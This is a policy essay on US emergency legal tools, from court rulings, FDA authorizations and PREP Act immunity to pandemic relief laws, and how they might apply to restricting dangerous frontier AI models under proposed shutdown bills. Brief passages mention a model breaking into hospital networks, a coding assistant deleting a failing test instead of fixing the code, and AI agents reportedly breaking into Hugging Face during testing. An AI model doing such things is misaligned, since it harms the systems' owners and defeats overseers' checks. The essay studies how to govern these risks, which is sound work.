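The pandemic rulings give both sides some support. The complaint that the Court gave no reasons applies much better to its June 2021 order than to its August 2021 eviction ruling, which it explained in eight pages, or to the vaccine rules, on which it heard argument. Critics have a stronger case against *Tandon*, which set a demanding constitutional test for the whole country in a few pages, without a hearing.

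A short hearing seems a good compromise for measures meant to last. *Emergency-Docket Experiments*, a law review essay on the Court's recent changes, finds that more procedure makes emergency rulings more transparent and gives lower courts better guidance. The OSHA case took three weeks longer than the second eviction case. That is a modest delay for a rule meant to last six months, but a measure meant to last two weeks would end before the hearing.

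### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

During the pandemic, one trial judge could block a federal policy for the whole country. A judge in Georgia blocked the contractor mandate this way in December 2021, protecting companies that had never sued. The Supreme Court restricted this power in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), holding by six votes to three that judges probably have no authority to issue an injunction broader than the plaintiffs need. The case arose from President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, but the justices considered only how broad the injunctions could be.

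The restriction has large gaps. Sometimes only a nationwide injunction can fully protect the plaintiffs, especially when they are states. People can also bring a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. Thirteen days after the ruling, a New Hampshire judge provisionally approved a nationwide class of affected children and blocked the citizenship order for all of them. Justice Alito had warned that the Court's ruling would have little practical effect if judges approved such classes too easily.

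The other alternative is to challenge an agency's rule directly. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, lets courts "set aside" unlawful agency action. The Supreme Court has not settled whether this means canceling a rule for everyone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act*. Lower courts have mostly continued to do so. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* describes one decision holding that courts can still cancel a rule for people who did not sue.

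Courts still issue nationwide injunctions, but less often. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 in the five months before the ruling and 16 in the year after it. Part of the decline may have causes other than the ruling, such as the president issuing fewer executive orders.

*CASA* would not have saved the eviction moratorium or the OSHA rule, because the courts suspended or canceled those measures directly instead of issuing injunctions. It would have mattered more for the contractor mandate, which the president ordered. The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president's own actions, so challengers usually have to wait until an agency carries out the order.

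The government can benefit from the wait before challengers can show an injury. In August 2026 the Court let officials go ahead with an executive order on elections because the order "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the Executive Branch." The states that had sued could not yet show an injury. But such an order does not restrict anyone outside the executive branch, and once an agency uses it to command a company, the company can sue.

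Since *CASA*, the Court has also given its interim orders more weight. In July 2025, it wrote in *Trump v. Boyle* that such orders should guide lower courts in similar cases, though they do not finally settle the law. A month later, Justice Gorsuch went further, writing that their reasoning "binds lower courts." The Court had already treated some of its pandemic orders this way. In *Tandon*, the majority complained that it was rejecting the same appeals court's approach to California's worship rules for the fifth time.

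### Two weeks or two years

The government might order a developer to withdraw a frontier model for two weeks while engineers repair the networks it can attack. Four of the five pandemic measures in the table lasted at least that long before a court blocked them across any entire state. The June 2026 letter that made Anthropic withdraw two models fits this pattern, since public access to one of them returned after 18 days.

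The OSHA rule suggests that courts could quickly block an emergency order on AI. A large AI developer has lawyers ready and far more at stake than a typical landlord, and a trial judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. The developer could probably show irreparable harm, because it would have trouble recovering lost sales from the government. The government's best answer would be evidence of the danger. If officials could show a judge on the first day that the model had broken into hospital networks, two weeks of lost revenue would look small. They would still need a plausible legal basis, but the first eviction order's survival suggests they might not have to prove that their reading of the statute was the best one.

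A two-year restriction would need a much stronger legal basis. The Supreme Court would probably rule on it within the first few months, and that ruling could determine whether the restriction stayed in force for most of the remaining time. By then the legal question would usually matter more than the first reports of danger. Judges would also ask why Congress had not acted, and what officials had learned that might allow a narrower rule.

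The government could not avoid court review by repeatedly renewing a two-week order. The CDC kept extending its first eviction moratorium until a majority of the Supreme Court justices would not allow another extension without a new law. Renewals would also keep a legal challenge alive, because courts can rule on a lapsed measure if officials are likely to bring it back.

Officials might want to issue an order they expect the courts to block, as Biden did in August 2021, because even three weeks in force could be enough to fix the worst weaknesses. This is hard to reconcile with the rule of law, and it could leave officials less time to use later orders. If the Supreme Court blocked the first AI order and gave its reasons, lower courts would apply them to the next one and might block it within days, even if the danger were much greater.

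## Removing legal obstacles: emergency authorization and PREP Act immunity

Companies have a reason to sue over emergency orders that restrict them. The health department also had two tools that removed legal obstacles for companies that wanted to help. Emergency use authorizations let these companies supply medical products that the FDA had not approved, and a declaration under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) protected them from most lawsuits over those products.

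Congress left emergency authorizations to the FDA's discretion and barred courts from reviewing PREP Act declarations. These limits on judicial review are one reason the COVID-19 PREP Act declaration has outlasted the eviction and vaccine rules by years.

### Using a product before the FDA approves it

The maker of a new drug or vaccine normally has to show that the product is safe and effective, usually through three phases of human trials that take years. In an emergency, the FDA can authorize a product on less evidence. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a senior official must first determine that there is an actual or potential emergency involving a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency use, and the FDA judges each product separately.

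To authorize a product for emergency use, the FDA must conclude that the disease is serious or life-threatening, that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. It must also be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", but the FDA does not have to find that it works. The Food and Drug Law Institute's history *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) contrasts this standard with the strict test for ordinary approval. As far as practicable, the FDA must also make sure patients know the product is unapproved and that they may refuse it.

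Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) counted more than 400 COVID-19 authorizations in the first thirteen months, for products from ventilators to vaccines, based on varying kinds of evidence. The FDA asked vaccine makers for far more evidence than the statutory minimum. Its October 2020 guidance called for large trials with a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose.

The FDA required much less evidence for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted. On March 28, 2020, it authorized hospitals to give stockpiled hydroxychloroquine and a related drug to COVID-19 patients who could not join a trial. The evidence was mostly laboratory work and anecdotal reports from doctors. In early June, a large British trial found that the drug did not help hospitalized patients. Reports of heart problems had also accumulated, and the FDA revoked the authorization on June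 15, after 79 days.

The FDA could move that fast because it may revoke an authorization once the product no longer meets the standard for authorization, or whenever revocation is appropriate to protect public health. To withdraw an ordinary approval, it generally has to offer the maker a hearing first. Being able to revoke the authorization easily limited the damage from a low standard that had let hydroxychloroquine, a useless treatment for COVID-19, into hospitals. But the drug was still approved for malaria and lupus, so doctors could keep prescribing it for COVID-19.

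The FDA had authorized four COVID-19 treatments by November 9, 2020, but outsiders had trouble checking its reasoning because it didn't consistently publish its scientific reviews, which it does publish for new drugs. GAO's *COVID-19* (2020) recommended that the agency publish them for every authorization.

The emergency authorizations are only now ending. The FDA revoked those for three vaccines on August 27, 2025, when it approved the vaccines for narrower groups, according to RAPS's *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions* (2025). On June 29, 2026, the health secretary determined that circumstances no longer justified the rest. The authorizations for tests, masks and other devices end on December 26, 2026, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Public Inspection* (2026), and those for drugs and biological products end in June 2027 (FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*).

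### What the PREP Act protects

Congress passed the PREP Act in December 2005. The health secretary can use it after finding that a disease or other health threat is a public health emergency or at credible risk of becoming one. The secretary publishes a declaration in the Federal Register that lists the protected products, called covered countermeasures. For each one, the U.S. Code requires the declaration to specify the disease, the period, the population, the geographic area, and whether protection depends on how the product is distributed. The secretary can amend a declaration but can't remove protection retroactively.

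PREP Act immunity protects a covered product's manufacturers and their suppliers, its distributors, the people who administer it, the officials and organizations that run the program, and the United States. It bars claims for death, physical or emotional injury, fear of injury, and property damage, including lost business, arising at any stage from design to use.

The PREP Act covers only drugs, biological products, medical devices and approved respirators, and the FDA must generally have approved or authorized them or allowed their testing. An emergency use authorization therefore both let a company supply a product and made that product eligible for immunity under the Act.

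People can still sue for willful misconduct, but only over a death or serious physical injury. The defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Congress specified that recklessness is not enough.

The procedure is nearly as demanding. Under the U.S. Code's *Covered countermeasure process*, the person must first apply to a federal compensation fund and can sue only after a decision or 240 days without one. Anyone who accepts the fund's money can't sue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022). The lawsuit must be filed in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., where three judges decide whether it can proceed. The complaint must include an affidavit from a doctor who did not treat the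 patient, and the plaintiff can't demand the defendant's documents until the judges have ruled on any request to dismiss the case.

Manufacturers also have a further defense. Conduct that federal health law regulates does not count as willful misconduct unless the government has brought an enforcement action and obtained a penalty or similar remedy. Even a patient with proof that a company knowingly shipped dangerous vaccine would probably have to wait for the government to act.

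### A declaration that keeps growing

Health Secretary Azar issued the COVID-19 declaration on March 10, 2020, and backdated its protection to February 4. He and his successors have amended it twelve times. The main changes, as the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025) describes them, were these:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | Added approved respirators, after the CARES Act made them eligible |
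| August 2020 | Let pharmacists give routine vaccines to children aged 3 to 18 |
| December 2020 | Added private distribution channels, care by video across state lines, and some decisions not to give a scarce product |
| February–March 2021 | Let dentists, veterinarians, students and recently retired staff, among others, give COVID-19 vaccines |
| May 2023 | Kept much of the protection in force until the end of 2024, although the public health emergency was ending |
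| December 2024 | Extended much of it to December 31, 2029 |

Several of these changes concerned staffing more than lawsuits. While a declaration is in effect, no state may enforce a rule about a covered product that conflicts with the federal one. HHS used this power to override state laws on who could give vaccines. This was probably the Act's most useful effect for ordinary people. Most Americans vaccinated against COVID-19 got their shots at a pharmacy, and nearly 90 percent of the population lived within five miles of one in 2022, according to HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024).

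The extension of immunity to 2029 is harder to defend. The public health emergency ended on May 11, 2023, but the secretary could keep the immunity in place by finding that COVID-19 still posed a "credible risk" of a future emergency. A secretary could make that finding about many diseases at almost any time, and no court can review it. Some protections did lapse in 2023, such as the one for pharmacists who give children routine vaccines other than flu and COVID-19 shots.

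### What injured people received

In place of the right to sue, Congress offered injured people the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. It pays medical expenses, lost income and death benefits when a covered product seriously injures or kills someone. It doesn't pay for pain and suffering or for a lawyer. Applicants must file within a year of receiving the product, and courts can't review the program's decisions.

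The program publishes running totals. These are the COVID-19 claims as of June 1, 2026, from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), the page of the health agency that runs it:

| COVID-19 claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Still waiting for a decision | 6,745 |
| Decided | 7,407 |
| Denied | 7,298 |
| Found eligible | 109 |
| Paid so far | 60 |

The program has paid about one claim in 236. This rate alone doesn't prove that the program treats people unfairly, because anyone can file a claim, serious reactions to the vaccines are rare, and an illness that follows a vaccination may have another cause.

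The program denied 2,944 claims because it never received the medical records it wanted and 2,633 because the person filed too late. Together these make up 76 percent of all denials. It denied only 1,457 claims for failing to prove a covered injury, so most unsuccessful applicants never learned whether the government thought a vaccine had hurt them.

The program was also designed for far fewer claims. GAO's *COVID-19*, an audit, reports that the program received 491 claims in its first decade and roughly 27 times as many during the pandemic. By June 2024 it had decided only a quarter of all its claims. GAO attributed the delay to staff shortages, old computer systems and limited medical evidence on a new vaccine.

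Payments can be tiny because the program covers only what insurance and other benefits do not. HRSA (2025) lists a payment of $30.93 to a person who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, after a 2009 swine flu vaccine.

People injured by most routine vaccines, such as those for measles or seasonal flu, can claim under an older program with better terms. It has a longer filing deadline, pays lawyers' fees and allows appeals to a court. The program still did not cover COVID-19 vaccines in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

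### Nursing homes and vaccination without consent

Courts have enforced PREP Act immunity, but not in every case where defendants claimed it. Thousands of nursing home residents died early in the pandemic, and families sued under state law, alleging that the homes had failed to separate the sick or give staff masks. The homes replied that infection control involved covered countermeasures. They moved the cases to federal court, arguing that the PREP Act had replaced state law so completely that the families' claims were federal.

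Federal appeals courts repeatedly sent these cases back to state court. The Third Circuit did so in *Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings* in 2021, and the Ninth Circuit did so in *Saldana v. Glenhaven Healthcare* in 2022. The Ninth Circuit then applied *Saldana* to a nursing home in Oxnard, California, in a ruling reprinted in the *Oxnard Cert Petition* (2024). It also rejected the home's argument that it had been working under federal direction because, much as in Tyson's case, following regulations and official advice was not enough.

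These rulings sent the cases to state court and left state judges to decide whether the immunity applied. The federal health department's top lawyer had argued in January 2021 that it could cover a failure to use a countermeasure. The declaration gives a sensible example, in which a nurse with one dose gives it to the more vulnerable of two patients and the other sues. But it is hard to call a nursing home's failure to hand out any of its masks the "use" of a mask.

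State courts have mostly upheld PREP Act immunity when someone vaccinated a child without a parent's consent. In *Politella v. Windham Southeast School District* (2024), a school clinic in Vermont had given a six-year-old a COVID-19 vaccine although his father had refused permission. The state's supreme court held that the Act barred the family's claims. Maine's highest court reached a similar result in 2025.

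North Carolina's supreme court partly disagreed that year in *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education*. Workers at a school clinic had vaccinated a 14-year-old over his objection and without his mother's consent. The court agreed that the Act barred the battery claim but let the family sue under the state constitution. It reasoned that the losses Congress listed are the kinds that ordinary injury suits address, and that parental control and bodily integrity are different kinds of rights. Two dissenters answered that the Act covers "all claims for loss" under state law. The dissenters seem closer to the text, but the majority's discomfort is understandable. The compensation fund pays for serious injuries, so full immunity would leave the family of a healthy child vaccinated against his will with no remedy.

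### Did the companies need it?

Some historical evidence supports the view that vaccine makers won't supply an emergency program without protection from lawsuits. In 1976 insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine, and the program stalled until Congress made the federal government the defendant in their place. Congress created the liability shield for routine vaccines because it feared lawsuits would cause shortages. In 2020 companies were about to supply a new product to hundreds of millions of people after a few months of follow-up. Even a very rare side effect, or a common illness that juries blamed on the vaccine, could have produced thousands of lawsuits.

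The effect of PREP Act immunity in 2020 is impossible to measure. The immunity was in place before Operation Warp Speed signed its first vaccine purchase, so no manufacturer had to choose between supplying a vaccine without it and staying out. The companies were also getting billions of dollars, which gave them another reason to take part.

Even if the companies needed immunity, they didn't need the compensation for injured people to be so poor. A manufacturer gains nothing when the government rejects a claim for missing paperwork. Congress could have left the immunity unchanged and given injured people three years to file, help with records and a right of appeal. Taxpayers would have paid for this, and they also received most of the benefit of a fast vaccination campaign.

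Even if compensation were better, companies shielded from lawsuits would have less reason to be careful. For vaccines, the FDA makes up for much of this by reviewing trials and inspecting factories.

### Emergency repairs and ordinary AI products

The PREP Act can't protect most AI companies, because their products are not drugs, biological products, medical devices or respirators. Software that diagnoses an infection might count as a medical device, but a program that repairs a hospital's network would not.

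Suppose attackers start exploiting a new flaw in software that thousands of hospitals run. An AI developer has a model that can write and install patches over a weekend, and the government asks the developer to start immediately. One patch crashes a hospital's records system, surgeons postpone operations and a patient dies. The hospital could sue the developer for its losses, and the patient's family could sue for the death.

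Faulty software can cause widespread harm and lawsuits even without AI. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals postponed procedures. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. An AI developer's lawyers would have that case in mind when the government asked the company for help.

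This resembles the vaccine case in that the work is urgent, the public gets most of the benefit, and the company would act at the government's request with less testing than usual. The company could agree on liability by contract with a few hospitals, but not with thousands in a weekend.

Developers of ordinary chatbots and coding assistants, by contrast, already sell them widely without immunity, so there is little sign that fear of lawsuits is keeping these products off the market. Developers can test for as long as they like, and they keep the profits. No agency reviews the products before release as the FDA reviews a vaccine, so the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few outside pressures on developers to be careful.

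The best-known proposals nevertheless concern ordinary products. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI to serve a client and makes an error. In return, the developer would have to publish the model's specification and test results and document its known failures. The developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud or willful misconduct.

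Lummis argued that the bill would give developers predictable rules and professionals the information to judge a tool. Critics replied that it moves too much risk onto professionals and their clients. A doctor can check an AI's advice against a patient's chart, but can't inspect the model for a hidden defect. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project tentatively endorsed the bill, thought the disclosure rules were too weak because a company that preferred secrecy could accept liability instead.

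Dean Ball proposed a broader exchange in 2025. Developers could submit to a private standards body licensed by the government in return for protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. He thinks juries deciding case by case are a poor way to set technical standards. But standards bodies might compete for developers by asking less of them. In 2024, Cristian Trout used nuclear power as the model for a plan to make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and require them to carry insurance. Unlike the PREP Act, his plan starts from the assumption that victims will be paid. The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would instead make AI developers easier to sue by treating their systems as products under federal law.

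None of these four was designed for a weekend of emergency repairs. A law that was would have to settle the same five points as the PREP Act:

| Point to define | PREP Act | Possible shield for emergency AI repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Covered tool | Medical products under FDA control, and approved respirators | A named AI tool, doing a stated job on listed systems |
| Trigger | An emergency, or a credible risk of one | A written government request about a specific, active threat |
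| Duration | Whatever the secretary chooses, with extensions | Thirty days of work, with one renewal |
| Compensation | Limited fund, one year to file, no appeal | Guaranteed money for patients and system owners, with an appeal |
| Misconduct exception | Willful misconduct only | Recklessness too, and hiding a known flaw |

The time limit should apply to when the work is done, however late the harm is discovered. If a repair made in the first week corrupts hospital records that nobody opens for a year, the developer should still be protected and the hospital should still be able to claim from the fund.

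If recklessness were enough to lose immunity under the misconduct exception, a developer might refuse to help, because almost any rushed repair can look reckless afterward. The law could address this by protecting developers that follow a list of required steps, such as testing on a copy of the system, keeping a way to undo the change and stopping when a hospital reports trouble. Copying the PREP Act's special defense for manufacturers would be a mistake, because it relies on a regulator to punish misconduct first, and no federal agency supervises AI developers as the FDA supervises drug companies.

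### Why an agency can't do this alone

Most claims for injury and lost business come from state law. A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it the power to do so, and no statute lets an agency cancel claims against AI developers in general. Agencies would have to combine older laws that each cover part of the problem.

The Defense Production Act's liability protection might help if the government could treat the repairs as a rated order for services, though it may not cover claims by injured people. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the homeland security secretary limit the liability of companies that sell approved antiterrorism technology, which can include software. But the limit applies only to claims connected with an act of terrorism, so it would probably not cover a repair that crashed a hospital's computers before anyone attacked them.

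Public Law 85-804, enacted in 1958, looks more useful. During a national emergency, it lets certain agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. The hospital and the family could still sue, and the government would pay. This treats victims better than the PREP Act does, but the developer would still have to go through the lawsuits, and the agency would need to sign a contract before the work began.

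An agency also can't create a compensation fund without money from Congress. The PREP Act sets up a fund but puts no money in it. In March 2020, Congress let the health department transfer part of its emergency appropriations to the fund to cover COVID-19 claims.

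## How fast Congress acted, and what only Congress could do

Congress passed three pandemic laws in March 2020, each far larger than the one before. None took more than eight days from introduction to the president's signature.

| Law | Introduced | House vote | Senate vote | Signed | Days | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supplemental appropriation | March 4 | March 4, 415–2 | March 5, 96–1 | March 6 | 2 | $8.3 billion |
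| Families First Act | March 11 | March 14, 363–40 | March 18, 90–8 | March 18 | 7 | $192 billion |
| CARES Act | March 19 | March 27, voice vote | March 25, 96–0 | March 27 | 8 | $2 trillion |

The first law paid mainly for vaccine research, medical supplies and state health departments. The Families First Act made COVID-19 tests free, expanded food aid and gave many workers paid sick leave. The CARES Act sent most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. It also provided forgivable loans for small businesses and money for hospitals, states and airlines.

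The eight days for the CARES Act run from the day Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell introduced his version. The bill that officially became law was older, because tax bills have to start in the House. The Senate took a health insurance tax bill that the House had passed in 2019 and replaced its entire text.

### Why it was possible

By late March, the economic harm was obvious to Congress. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen by about a third in five weeks. On March 26, the day before the House voted on the CARES Act, the Labor Department reported 3.3 million new unemployment claims in a single week, nearly five times the previous record.

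The bills also gave something to nearly everyone. The government borrowed the money, so no industry had to pay for another's relief, and few lobbyists had a reason to delay the bills.

Party leaders bypassed the committees that normally write laws. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin negotiated the Families First Act with House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and settled much of the CARES Act with Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Senate Democrats blocked the CARES Act twice, on March 22 and 23, while they bargained for more hospital money and closer supervision of loans to large companies. The Senate passed it two days later with no votes against.

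This cooperation did not last. In May the House passed a $3 trillion bill that the Senate never took up. The CARES Act's eviction moratorium and $600 supplement expired in late July, and Congress did not pass another large relief package until late December.

### The August memoranda

Talks broke down on August 7, 2020, and the next day President Trump signed three memoranda and an executive order. The memoranda replaced part of the unemployment supplement, postponed some payroll taxes and extended a pause on student loan payments. The order asked health officials to consider whether halting evictions was necessary, and the CDC issued a moratorium within a month.

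The lost-wages payments show how much less a president can do alone. The CARES Act had paid $600 a week for up to 17 weeks. The lost-wages program paid $300 a week in federal money for up to six weeks, and states could add $100. It also left out people whose ordinary unemployment benefit was below $100 a week, who were among the lowest paid.

The new payments also took longer to arrive. States began paying the CARES Act supplement about two weeks after the president signed the law. Arizona started the new payments about as quickly, in August, but most states did not start until September or later, because they had to apply to FEMA and reprogram old computer systems for a program that would soon end.

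Congress had written the $600 into law. For the $300, the president relied on a part of the Stafford Act that lets FEMA help disaster victims with "other necessary expenses or serious needs". The same Act has a separate program for people who lose their jobs in a disaster, but it covers only those who do not qualify for other unemployment benefits. The August payments arguably bypassed that limit. No court ruled on the question, probably because nobody had much reason to sue. The payments cost landlords and employers nothing, and a state that disliked the program could decline to join, as South Dakota did.

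The payroll tax memorandum had even less effect. The president could postpone the tax but not cancel it, so most private employers kept withholding it to avoid leaving their staff with a bill the following year.

### The price of haste

In March 2020, Congress decided to pay out aid quickly and check eligibility afterward. The CARES Act let self-employed people claim unemployment aid largely by certifying their own eligibility. It also barred the Small Business Administration from requiring tax returns from applicants for its disaster loans. Lenders began taking applications for the separate forgivable loans a week after the law passed, and the first $349 billion ran out 13 days later.

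GAO estimated in 2023 that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent, of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that more than $200 billion of the agency's $1.2 trillion in pandemic loans and grants had potentially gone to fraudsters, while the agency itself put likely fraud at $36 billion. The inspector general counted payments that showed warning signs, and the agency counted only those it still thought fraudulent after further review, so the true figure may lie between the two. The homeland security department's inspector general found that more than $3.7 billion of the August payments were improper, most of them potentially fraudulent.

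Some of this fraud was unavoidable if help was to arrive quickly, but much of it was not. The agency estimates that 86 percent of the likely loan fraud happened in the first nine months, before it had tightened its checks. In January 2023 federal auditors compared loan applications with Social Security records, which a computer could have done before the money went out, and found 69,323 questionable numbers behind $5.4 billion in loans.

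Rental aid had the opposite problem. State and local programs often demanded extensive paperwork from tenants and landlords who were already in trouble. By the end of July 2021, they had distributed about $5.1 billion, or 11 percent, of the $46.5 billion Congress had approved.

Congress built oversight into the CARES Act. It created a special inspector general for the Treasury's loans, a committee of existing inspectors general and a five-member congressional commission, and it required regular reports from GAO. The president resisted some of this. In his signing statement, he rejected letting the special inspector general report to Congress without presidential supervision. Less than two weeks later, he removed the acting Pentagon inspector general, whom his fellow inspectors general had just chosen to lead the new committee. The congressional commission never got a chair. The auditors still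 found a great deal of fraud, but mostly after the money had been paid out.

### What a president could not supply

The Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has appropriated. Even the August payments, which the president capped at $44 billion, came from FEMA's disaster fund. Congress had added $45 billion to that fund in March through the CARES Act.

Only Congress can create a federal crime or impose a duty that no existing statute supports. The Families First Act, for example, required many employers to give paid sick leave and required health insurers to cover COVID-19 tests without charging patients. Immunity from lawsuits, such as the PREP Act provides, also depends on a statute.

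A statute also leaves much less room for legal challenge. The CARES Act's eviction moratorium lasted until it expired, whereas a court stopped the CDC's.

Executive action on AI has already run into the first of these limits. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks developers to let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before they share them with other partners. It also sets up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related security flaws and promises security tools to states and local authorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers can decline the review and that the order relies on existing appropriations. The Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it for the coming fiscal year.

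### Two bills with an emergency power

Two House bills from July 2026 set out in detail how the government could stop a dangerous AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the *AI Kill Switch Act*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act*.

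| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Trigger | A listed type of incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| How long the order lasts | No stated limit | 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days | Only constitutional claims at first; full review of the 90-day order |
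| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if willful |

The Kill Switch Act would also require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and cut off users, under rules due 90 days after enactment. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and brought in at least $500 million the year before.

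The bill is poorly suited to some dangers. Suppose again that testers discover, two days after a model's release, that it will break into hospital networks for anyone who asks. The homeland security secretary could do nothing until an incident had occurred, which in cases of misuse would generally require ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill might not cover a new model at all, because the model would have earned nothing the year before. The text leaves unclear whether the revenue test counts only the individual model's revenue or that of all the company's similar systems.

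The trigger for misbehavior by the model itself is very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the definition could cover a programming assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The order would have to be proportionate, but it would have no expiry date, and the bill does not specify when the secretary must lift it.

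The FRONTIER Act handles the hospital example much better. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that gives people otherwise unavailable help with a cyberweapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without first warning the company if the danger was too imminent. The secretary could not just reissue that order when it expired. A longer order would need written findings, and each renewal would need new ones.

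For up to 45 days, no court could block a provisional order except on constitutional grounds. That would give the government time to repair the networks but leave a developer with little recourse if the secretary was wrong. The main safeguard would be a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the secretary would have to show that the evidence supports the order. A company could reasonably object that the secretary would be judging his own order.

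In return for this power, the bill would make its procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Orders issued for that purpose under export controls or the Defense Production Act would be unenforceable. This is a sensible trade if the new procedure works, but if it has a gap, officials would have no older law to fall back on.

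The FRONTIER Act also borrows from the PREP Act. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside organizations to assess their safety measures. Those organizations would be protected from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed willful misconduct, as the PREP Act defines it, but the bill includes no compensation fund for victims. The protection seems too generous, because an assessor hired by the developer already has a reason to be lenient with its client.

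Neither bill provides money for protecting the hospitals or power companies that a dangerous model might attack.

### Where the bills stand

Both bills were still in committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, and he will join the leadership of a Democratic House in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

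The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had hoped to move sooner. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems.

Much of the disagreement is over state law and has little to do with emergencies. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. When an earlier draft appeared in June, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On November 19, Trahan published a revised summary under which states could keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no new bill text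 had followed. Congress could avoid this dispute by voting on the emergency power separately.

Opposition to regulation itself would be harder to get around. Roll Call reported that in September House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that AI companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". The president might veto an AI law, whereas in March 2020 his administration wanted a COVID-19 law and sent its treasury secretary to negotiate it.

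### Can Congress regulate as fast as it spends?

The eight days Congress took to pass the CARES Act are a poor guide to how long an AI shutdown law would take. The costs of a shutdown would fall on a few companies, which would know they were affected and could afford to lobby against it.

The March 2020 laws did include some regulation. One law, which took a week to pass, required employers to provide sick leave. Congress made this acceptable by refunding the cost through tax credits and exempting companies with 500 or more employees. Insurers had to cover tests at no charge to patients and got no refund, but the cost was small compared with what an AI developer would lose if it had to withdraw its main product.

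Other laws suggest that Congress needs several weeks to regulate powerful companies, even when it hurries. On June 25, 2002, the telephone company WorldCom disclosed a huge accounting fraud. Thirty-five days later, President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put costly new duties on every company listed on an American stock exchange. In 2024, Congress took 50 days to pass a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. TikTok lobbied hard against it, but Congress attached it to a foreign aid package that many members wanted to pass. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law, though President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it.

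Congress might act faster if it paid developers for part of what a shutdown cost them. But taxpayers would then be compensating a company for releasing a dangerous product, which many members would find hard to defend. Compensating the hospitals and businesses that relied on the model would be easier to justify and would win the bill more support.

### Writing the law before the crisis

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley quickly in part because it had already done most of the work. The House had passed a weaker bill in April 2002, and a Senate committee had approved the stronger one a week before WorldCom's disclosure. Supporters therefore had a bill ready when the scandal made opponents afraid to resist it.

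The Kill Switch Act is a smaller example. A draft was dated July 13, 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, so Lieu and Moran were able to introduce the bill two days after the disclosure. But people who draft a law before a crisis have to guess what the crisis will look like, and this bill probably would not have covered the incident that drew attention to it, because the break-in began as structured testing, which the bill excludes.

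Drafting a bill in advance saves only the time it takes to write one. Most of the delay comes from reaching agreement, and members who object to a shutdown power before an emergency may still object during one. But early drafting can settle details that Congress handled badly in March 2020, such as which checks to make before paying and who oversees the spending.

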